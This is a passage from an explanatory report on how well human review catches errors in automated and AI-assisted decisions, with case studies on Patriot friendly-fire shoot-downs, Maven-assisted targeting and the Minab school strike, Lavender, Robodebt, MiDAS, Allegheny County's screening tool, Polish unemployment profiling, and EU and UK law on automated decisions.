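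Sentinel is a harder case. Kim and colleagues argue that its detailed reasoning, cited data and human oversight fit the revised guidance. Those features help a clinician review an alert about a patient's gradual weight gain. They help much less with an emergency alert that requires contact within an hour, and not at all when the agent decides a reading needs no action, because no clinician receives a recommendation to review.

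## Defence systems: target approval and automatic defensive fire

Armed forces need human checks on both automatic defensive fire and target approval. A missile-defence crew may have only seconds to stop a mistaken shot, so people have to make most of the important decisions before an attack begins. Staff planning an air campaign may have days, but they must review a long list of targets that software helped to compile. They can still approve a wrong target because there are too many to check or because every reviewer relies on the same outdated record.

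### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks objects by radar and classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. In semi-automatic mode an operator must order each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

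On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings the following year. The battery's software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, wasn't working, probably because of a power failure. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

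The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. By the usual definition there was a human in the loop, but almost everything the crew knew about the target came from the system that had misclassified it. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on those expected from Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The board also found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq. It concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

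The second aircraft was an American F/A-18 Hornet, shot down on 2 April. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a battery whose radar showed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of interference between radars. The battery had kept its launchers on standby as a precaution, but its fire control was in automatic mode. When an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", the system fired without a further command. She seems to have thought the decision to fire was still to come, but her order was in practice the last checkpoint.

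The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that Patriot had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. It also found that the identification equipment performed poorly, that batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace, and that crews had learned to trust a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

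The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, most of which did not face heavy missile attacks. The board estimated that these flights gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With two million chances, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to shoot down two aircraft. A setting that suits heavy missile attacks can therefore be far too permissive when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

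Before any attack, commanders can keep friendly aircraft out of certain areas, require an order for each shot when few missiles are expected, or train crews on false alarms. These measures depend on the crew knowing which situation they are in, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had poor communications with anyone who could have told them.

Slower defensive fire also carries risks. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes an Army report on the strike that killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. The report called the wider bombardment the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. Defenders intercepted most of the incoming weapons, and a rule requiring a minute's thought before each shot would presumably have let more through. The drone that killed the six soldiers went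 undetected, so faster approval could not have saved them, though better detection or stronger shelters might have.

### From data to a strike

A planned strike passes through more hands. The table gives a simplified sequence and what a person can do at each checkpoint.

| Step | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Analysts record what a site is and who uses it | Correct an outdated record |
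| Nomination | Staff and software match sites to the aims of the campaign | Leave the site off the list |
| Vetting | Intelligence staff check whether the record is still accurate | Remove the target or ask for new images |
| Legal review | A lawyer considers whether the site is a lawful target and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive | Advise against the strike |
| Approval | A commander weighs the military value and the risks | Refuse or postpone |
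| Strike | A crew launches the weapon | Abort before launch, or sometimes afterwards |

Only the people at the data and vetting steps routinely ask whether the record is true, while the lawyer and the commander mostly judge what follows from it. If the file describes a school as a naval headquarters, a lawyer can apply the law correctly and still clear a strike on the school.

The American military now runs much of this sequence through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data and draws on large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can plan strikes in Maven by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. According to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify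 top-priority targets and help choose weapons for its campaign against Iran. Maven is therefore a decision-support system, although it affects almost every step before the launch.

The public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. An experimental Air Force targeting program tested in 2021 was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. Current models may well recognise objects better, but a model can correctly identify a two-storey building without detecting that it has become a school.

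### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known claims about approval becoming a formality concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. They said that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 men as suspects.

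The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and then allowed staff to rely on the lists. One officer said he dealt with dozens of targets a day and spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It added that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition and the army's own restrictions.

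Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records. Both accounts include a human decision, but they differ on whether the analyst had other evidence and took the time to use it. Officers could have skipped an independent examination under pressure even though a directive required it, and the six officers may not have seen how every unit worked.

If the officers are right, the check could catch very few of the system's mistakes. Checking a target's sex would reveal that the software had marked a woman, but not that it had confused a militant with a man of the same name or followed a phone that had changed hands. With a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would be there by mistake, although the army did not strike everyone on it.

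At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes to check. The officer must have had other duties, but the number of targets alone may not explain such short checks. Confidence in the 90% figure, or pressure from superiors for more targets, could shorten a review even when there is time for a longer one.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike is the best-documented case of a wrong target passing through an AI-assisted approval process, although the official inquiry has not been published and much of what is known comes from anonymous sources.

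Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the school site as parts of an American Tomahawk missile, which Iran doesn't have. The school was less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that new walls and entrances separated the two by 2017, and a 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website, according to Military Times.

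The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose Central Command ran the campaign, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having achieved nothing for human rights.

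Press reports in March gave death tolls of at least 168 or 175, but later counts are lower and closer together. In April, Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). Bloomberg puts the number of children killed at 123 or more. The UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

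### What officials say about the inquiry

The most detailed account of the inquiry is Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials directly involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg about a series of small errors rather than one disastrous decision. They said an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. The database continued to list the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

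Someone detected the problem years in advance, but the correction never reached the database that supplied the case. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes this database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entries. Its replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. According to the same account, staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

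Officials also described unusual pressure, as the administration wanted an overwhelming opening strike. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. The inquiry's officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

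Staff who expect software to check for old data will take the absence of a warning as evidence that the data are current, which could do a great deal of harm. This resembles the errors of omission described earlier, in which people fail to act because no alert came. The error at Minab may have been worse because, according to Palantir, nobody had assigned that check to Maven.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. People familiar with its contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, and that staff often understand what a tool does differently from how the contract describes it. Palantir's denial could therefore be accurate even if the way staff used Maven contributed to the strike.

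The other reports differ on how much AI mattered. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, because people had maintained the outdated data. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in selecting the target. Bloomberg reported that the site entered Maven with its old classification and appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. These accounts suggest that Maven carried a human error forward and that people trusted the result too much, but they do not show that software decided to attack a school.

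The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images of that age would date from around 2019, after the walls and play markings had appeared. Either the images were older than reported, they were too poor to show the changes, or someone missed the changes. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the unpublished report would presumably show which is right.

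The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials said in October the inquiry had been all but complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was still going on. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give a committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. That deadline would give the committee little leverage as long as the Pentagon says the inquiry isn't finished.

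### Why so many reviewers could miss the same error

The target passed review by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. As with the double approvals discussed earlier, extra reviewers add little protection when they share the same mistake, and here they all seem to have relied on the same wrong database entry.

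Target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence is accurate, is a possible source of independent evidence, but American doctrine makes it optional. The Decoder quotes a former senior intelligence official who found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it started the formal vetting process.

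The military's civilian-harm teams might also have helped. They map schools, hospitals and homes around a target, estimate who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of these teams, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Officials said nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had not included the team in planning. These reviews had been routine in recent years but were never mandatory.

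A full team could not have examined every target in the time available. If a proper check takes two hours, ten people working 12-hour days for five days could complete 300 checks, and one person could complete 30, out of more than 1,000 targets. The team would therefore have needed to triage the targets, starting with those closest to homes and schools. A site that had a public website and lay beside a military base would have been a good candidate for an early check, but officials say it's uncertain whether such a review would have caught the mistake.

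Mistakes like this happened before AI-assisted targeting. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases used to validate targets did not have the embassy's correct location, and that nobody in the review process had caught the error. The embassy had moved to the site about three years earlier. The similarity to Minab suggests that better record-keeping would have mattered in both cases, with or without AI. Maven may have increased the number of targets that staff can prepare before anyone notices a bad record.

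The planners of the Minab strike were also under less time pressure than a missile crew. A building that had stood in the same place for years would still be there the next day, so they could have left doubtful sites for a later wave. Ships, weapons and personnel at a real base might disperse once the war began, but that is a stronger reason to strike a launcher early than a building that nobody had looked at closely in years.

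### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has civilian uses. Central Command has added open-source information, such as public data about a site's surroundings. It has also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

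These changes address the reported failures quite directly. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but nobody can tell how well the checks work without knowing how many bad records they missed.

Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst removes a target from one operation's list and nobody changes the source record, the same building can reappear on the next operation's list. The new warnings could also encourage the reliance that officials described, because staff now have a better reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe.

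A simpler safeguard would be an expiry date on each site's record. The system would block a site from being sent for approval unless someone had confirmed its use from recent evidence within, say, the past 90 days. Holding by default suits a fixed building better than a launcher about to fire. The rule would not depend on software detecting anything unusual about the site. But it would create a lot of work before a large campaign, and staff under pressure might renew records without looking at them, so auditors would have to check the evidence used for each renewal.

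### American and British policy

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set a minimum time for a decision or give a test of what is appropriate. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, who also co-authored the aircraft-identification experiment described earlier, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

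The flexible wording is practical because a single required procedure would not suit every situation. An officer planning a strike on a building should exercise more judgment over the target than a Patriot operator can over an incoming missile. But the wording also lets a commander call almost any level of judgment appropriate. Campaigners instead want a standard of meaningful human control, and this dispute is part of the wider debate over whether a person should be required.

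For Minab, the directive's scope may matter more than its wording. The directive governs weapon systems, and its central category is weapons that can select and engage targets once activated. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates chosen by people doesn't fit that category, however much software helped to choose them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This could bring systems such as Maven under closer review, but the directive would need a clear threshold for which software counts, since almost every modern strike involves some.

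In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI that is reliable and controllable, where controllable means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. It makes commanders accountable but doesn't require anyone to approve each strike.

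NSPM-11 also replaces the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". That guidance appears to include the 2024 framework that protected the human role in decisions about nuclear weapons. The published text of NSPM-11 contains no equivalent protection, though one may exist in its classified annex or in the further policies it provides for.

Another provision requires the Pentagon to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which forces depend, or substantially change it without government approval. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon over the company's position that the technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Under the new policy, any requirement for a human decision must come from the government rather than from a supplier's terms. This prevents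 a company from switching off a tool during a battle, but it also removes one outside restraint on the military's use of AI.

The military's targeting doctrine has moved in the same direction. Bloomberg reviewed an unpublished revision, approved in April 2026, and described it in an article carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future contrasts present systems, in which a human initiates actions, with systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that is a move from approval towards veto. The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

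The same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, expands the guidance on civilian harm and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the laws of war. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement is about present systems, so it neither contradicts the chapter's description of possible future systems nor gives any assurance about them.

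The Pentagon is also building an organisation to use them. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials issued the memo two months after Hegseth proposed the command.

Britain's main document is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout the ministry's work, not only in weapons, so it would apply to a British equivalent of Maven. It turns the ministry's ethical principles, which include human-centricity, responsibility and understanding, into requirements for teams that develop and use AI. It also provides for senior officers responsible for AI within the ministry's main organisations. A separate 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

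| | US Directive 3000.09 | UK JSP 936 and 2022 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Main scope | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | AI across defence, including decision support |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Context-appropriate human involvement" |
| Main safeguard | Senior review of certain weapons, plus testing | Risk management and assigned responsibility throughout a system's life |

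JSP 936 is better suited in scope than the American policy to preventing another Minab, because it can cover the data and software used to select a target. Its standard for human involvement is about as vague. Neither policy sets a figure for how many wrong targets reviewers should catch, so a force could comply with either while its reviewers caught hardly any.

### Speed, volume and the evidence that would decide

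Speed and better information can save lives on both sides. A force that finds a missile launcher an hour sooner may destroy it before it fires. Software can also compare every record on a target list with recent images and public maps each night, which no human team could do for thousands of sites. Several targeting experts hope that connected databases and more AI would expose errors like the one at Minab, where the information needed to save the school already existed. Precise identification may also protect civilians near genuine targets by letting a commander use a smaller weapon or choose a better time.

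Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, makes a more qualified version of this case in Military Times. He favours more autonomy and thinks automatic targeting works well in massive offensives against targets that aren't camouflaged. On his own front, where most targets are camouflaged, it captures fewer than half of them, so his operators still order every final strike.

The opposing argument is that staff given a faster tool may prepare more targets instead of checking the same number more carefully. If 50 analysts have 40 hours each, they can spend two hours on each of 1,000 targets, but only 24 minutes on each of 5,000. If longer checks catch more errors, five times as many targets will lead to more than five times as many wrong strikes. Software that makes each check quicker without making it worse would weaken this argument, so the quality of the check matters more than its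 length.

The Minab strike can't settle the question by itself. Other wrong targets may have gone unreported, so one known disaster among more than 1,000 targets doesn't give an error rate. Comparing campaigns is also difficult because serious errors are rare. If older methods misidentified five targets in 1,000 and AI-assisted ones two, investigators would need roughly 6,000 strikes by each method to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The campaigns would also differ in their targets, weapons and enemies.

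An armed force could get an answer sooner by running exercises. It could plant outdated records among real ones, including records of military sites that have become schools or clinics, and have separate teams review them with and without AI. If one method caught 60% of the planted errors and the other 80%, about 80 errors per method would usually be enough to detect the difference. Testers could then shorten the deadline or lengthen the list until the catch rate fell. They should also count the valid targets that reviewers rejected.

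Records from real operations would show whether the exercises were realistic, especially records of how long each reviewer spent on a target, what evidence they opened besides Maven's summary, and how often they removed a target. An independent team could then investigate a random sample of strikes, including those that prompted no complaint. If reviewers with AI caught more planted errors and the sampled strikes hit fewer wrong targets, the case for speed would be much stronger. The view that approval had become a formality would gain support if approval times shrank as target lists grew and reviewers caught a smaller share of planted errors.

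Investigators would need different measurements for automatic defensive fire. They would compare how many incoming weapons a battery stops with how many friendly or civilian aircraft it engages, in exercises that include failed identification signals, lost communications and false radar tracks. The battery's combat record should also count every encounter with a friendly aircraft, because Patriot's 2003 record looks almost flawless if it includes the nine missiles the system engaged but omits the two friendly aircraft.

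## Public services: human review of benefit, fraud and child-protection decisions

Public agencies usually have more time to review a decision than a missile crew does, but they can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. People learn of the mistake from a letter about a debt or a stopped payment, and the harm builds up over months as they fall behind on rent or borrow to repay money they never owed. Most can contest the result, so an agency can have a person review the case before the decision, on appeal, or both.

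### Why appeal is a poor substitute

Suppose software wrongly stops the benefits of 1,000 people. If 30% of them appeal and a tribunal corrects nine in ten of those cases, 270 people get their money back. If caseworkers instead checked every case before payments stopped and caught only 60% of the errors, 600 people would keep their benefits without missing a payment. Appeals would help as many people only if two thirds of those affected appealed.

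A successful appeal also comes too late to prevent much of the harm. Someone who loses a benefit of $600 a fortnight and waits six months for a hearing misses 13 payments, or $7,800. If the agency keeps paying until the hearing, it risks losing up to $7,800 to someone who wasn't entitled to it, but it may recover some of that later and can bear the loss much more easily than the claimant can.

Appeals are also an unreliable way to detect faulty software. A low number of appeals may mean that the decisions are right, or that people never received the letter, didn't understand it or couldn't find the documents they needed. A successful appeal settles only one case, so the software can keep making the same mistake after the agency repays the claimant.

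### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to recover overpaid benefits. According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, an automated process compared people's income in tax records with the figures held by the welfare agency and raised debts where the two differed. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax figures were annual, so the scheme relied on income averaging, which spreads the annual figure evenly over the year.

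Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in six months of work and then claims benefits for the six months she is unemployed. The full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and she loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above $100.

| | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | Benefit due on actual income | Benefit due on averaged income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | $2,000 | $1,000 | None claimed | None claimed |
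| 13 fortnights out of work | $0 | $1,000 | $600 | $150 |

She reported her income correctly and received the right amount. Averaging her income makes it look as if she was overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights and owes $5,850. The method works for people with steady incomes, but many people claim benefits because their income isn't steady.

Robodebt used simple division, not machine learning, for its central calculation. It did so much damage because the department removed the human check on the result. Staff had previously investigated mismatches themselves, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the debt, often with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes. The department had the power to demand those documents but left recipients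 to find them. In passages reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the official inquiry criticised the department for expecting people to prove earnings from up to five years earlier without having warned them that they would need to.

In effect, only the person accused of owing the debt could stop it, and if she said nothing, it stood. She often had no payslips and little idea how the department had arrived at the figure. The New Daily (2023) reports that one recipient, a Ms Masterton, told the inquiry she still did not know how or why her debt had been raised.

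The department raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication. That is about $4,300 each. The New Daily reports a smaller figure, more than $750 million from 381,000 people, because it counts only the money the department recovered.

Robodebt was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA. Individual complaints could not stop it. A recipient who went to the Federal Court in 2019 told the inquiry she had wanted to prove "on a larger scale" that the debts were unlawful. The inquiry eventually agreed, calling Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" in a passage quoted in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission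 into the Robodebt Scheme*.

Restoring a human approval step would not have been enough. A caseworker who saw only the tax figure, the reported income and the calculated debt could have approved all 400,000 debts in good faith. To find the error, she would have needed the person's fortnightly income, which the software didn't have.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. Robodebt generated only debt claims, but MiDAS also generated findings of fraud. It then automatically assessed huge fines and penalties, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021).

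Fraud requires an intent to deceive, and a mismatch between two records can't establish that. The employer may have entered the wrong date, or the claimant may have misread a question. Claimants who later sued said that the system sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud.

Payments could also stop before anyone had resolved a conflict in the information. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told state auditors that, for most programmes, MiDAS was programmed to allow a stop on payment when the agency received conflicting information about an important fact. Such a conflict is a reason to check which record is right before stopping payment.

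Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state re-examined some of them and found 93% of the findings wrong. That figure covers only the re-examined cases, though it is often quoted as the error rate for the whole system. The best-known estimate of the number of victims suggests a lower rate. The University of Michigan's STPP (2024), a science and technology policy programme, says the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, which is about 75% of the flagged cases if each was a different person. A 93% rate would mean almost 50,000. The re-examined cases may have been worse than the rest, but at either rate most of the fraud findings were wrong.

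A caseworker could have exposed the problem by checking 20 findings at random. She would have found about 19 errors if 93% of the findings were wrong, or about 15 if 75% were. The agency could have learned this in the first week, before it sent tens of thousands of letters.

These rates also show that the system's default of stopping payment without review was badly suited to the evidence. If only 7% of fraud findings are right, the earlier formula justifies that default only if paying a real fraudster for a while longer does about 13 times as much harm as cutting off an innocent person. Most people would consider cutting off an innocent person more harmful.

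Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals. But the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time. Those who joined the later lawsuit waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to STPP.

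Whether any part of MiDAS used machine learning is less clear than it is for Robodebt. A fixed rule that treats a mismatch or an unanswered questionnaire as fraud would be enough to produce the known failures. An agency that worries only about advanced AI could therefore build either system again.

### Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-protection hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model trained on past cases, has provided a score from 1 to 20 to help them. It uses welfare, health and criminal justice records to estimate how likely each child is to be placed outside the home and how likely someone is to report the child again. It displays the highest score for any child in the family.

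If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, but a call worker can still decide against investigating if a supervisor agrees.

For some time after the launch, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study whether workers followed wrong scores, which would have been unethical to test by experiment on real families. They examined 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, comparing the score each worker saw with the one the model should have produced.

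The workers did use the tool. After the launch they still investigated about 45% of reports, probably because the agency could not handle more, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of the reports that the correct score would have labelled mandatory, up from 58% before the launch.

Workers caught some of the tool's errors. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Even when the fault had lowered a high-risk child's placement score by more than 12 points, workers investigated about as often as when the mandatory label appeared.

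The investigators' findings suggest that these were good decisions. After visiting the families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score of 11 to 15 had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. These findings matter because the corrected score is only another estimate by the same model, so a worker who agreed with it could still have been wrong about the family.

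The workers could notice because they had evidence besides the score. The fault made some database queries return zero, so the model could score a family with a long history as if it had none. But the workers could open the same county records and see the real history, and they had also heard the call. They may not have realised that the score was wrong, but they only had to form their own view of the family and give it some weight.

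De-Arteaga and colleagues point to two other likely reasons. First, the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. Second, the tool showed only a number. A list of the model's inputs might have revealed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

The study's limits matter for anyone copying the design. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and because the researchers looked back at past decisions, they could not test which feature of the arrangement helped. Staff hired after 2016 may rely on the score more. Except at the very top of the scale, workers did not clearly investigate less when a score was too high. The evidence that they protected children whose scores were too low is therefore stronger than the evidence that they spared families needless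 investigations.

### Poland's unemployment profiles

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes a computer tool that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to measure how employable people were and decide what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers. The software added up the points and assigned one of three profiles.

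According to HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. The profile determined what assistance a person could apply for. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude that profiling excluded many people from employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal.

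Clerks changed fewer than one in 100 profiles, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category, which probably explains the low share more than the quality of the profiles does.

The Polish clerks spoke to people face to face and could learn things that none of the 22 answers covered, such as that a childcare problem would end in a month, but they had no practical way to act on what they heard. By contrast, a call worker in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could investigate a family with a low score on her own judgment, and needed approval only to drop a case that the tool had labelled mandatory.

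### What European law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, restricts decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a social benefit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes 2017 guidance in which Europe's data-protection authorities insisted that human involvement must be more than "a token review". Article 22 therefore still applies if a clerk simply approves every score.

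The article has three exceptions, for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Public agencies will mostly rely on the second, because legislation usually governs benefits. The authorising law must provide its own suitable safeguards, so a claimant's protection depends heavily on how well legislators wrote that law.

A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice widened the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that calculated scores and sold them to lenders, argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that the score itself can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a person could be left without protection, because the bureau would claim it had decided nothing and the bank couldn't explain the score.

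The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that a central office sends to local caseworkers. If they nearly always follow it, the score itself may count as the decision, even if a caseworker signs the letter. The court did not specify how often they would have to follow it. A tool like Poland's would be much easier to challenge on this basis than one like Allegheny's, where workers declined to investigate a third of the cases labelled mandatory.

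Regulators have begun to enforce Article 22 with very large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, partly because software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* explains the authority's view that a human review must be able to change the outcome and that Uber's could not. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that there is no final judgment yet. Article 22 also applies to public agencies.

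People also need to know how a decision was made before they can contest it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, Rijo reports. Someone in Ms Masterton's position could use that right to learn that her debt was calculated from averaged income. The GDPR may change, however. EU governments have agreed a negotiating position on amendments, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament had yet to begin.

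### The United Kingdom after February 2026

Britain has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework built on safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may usually make such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

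For benefits, this could move human review from before the decision to afterwards, when it would help only those who ask for it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, so an agency has less freedom to automate a disability benefit than a benefit that depends only on income.

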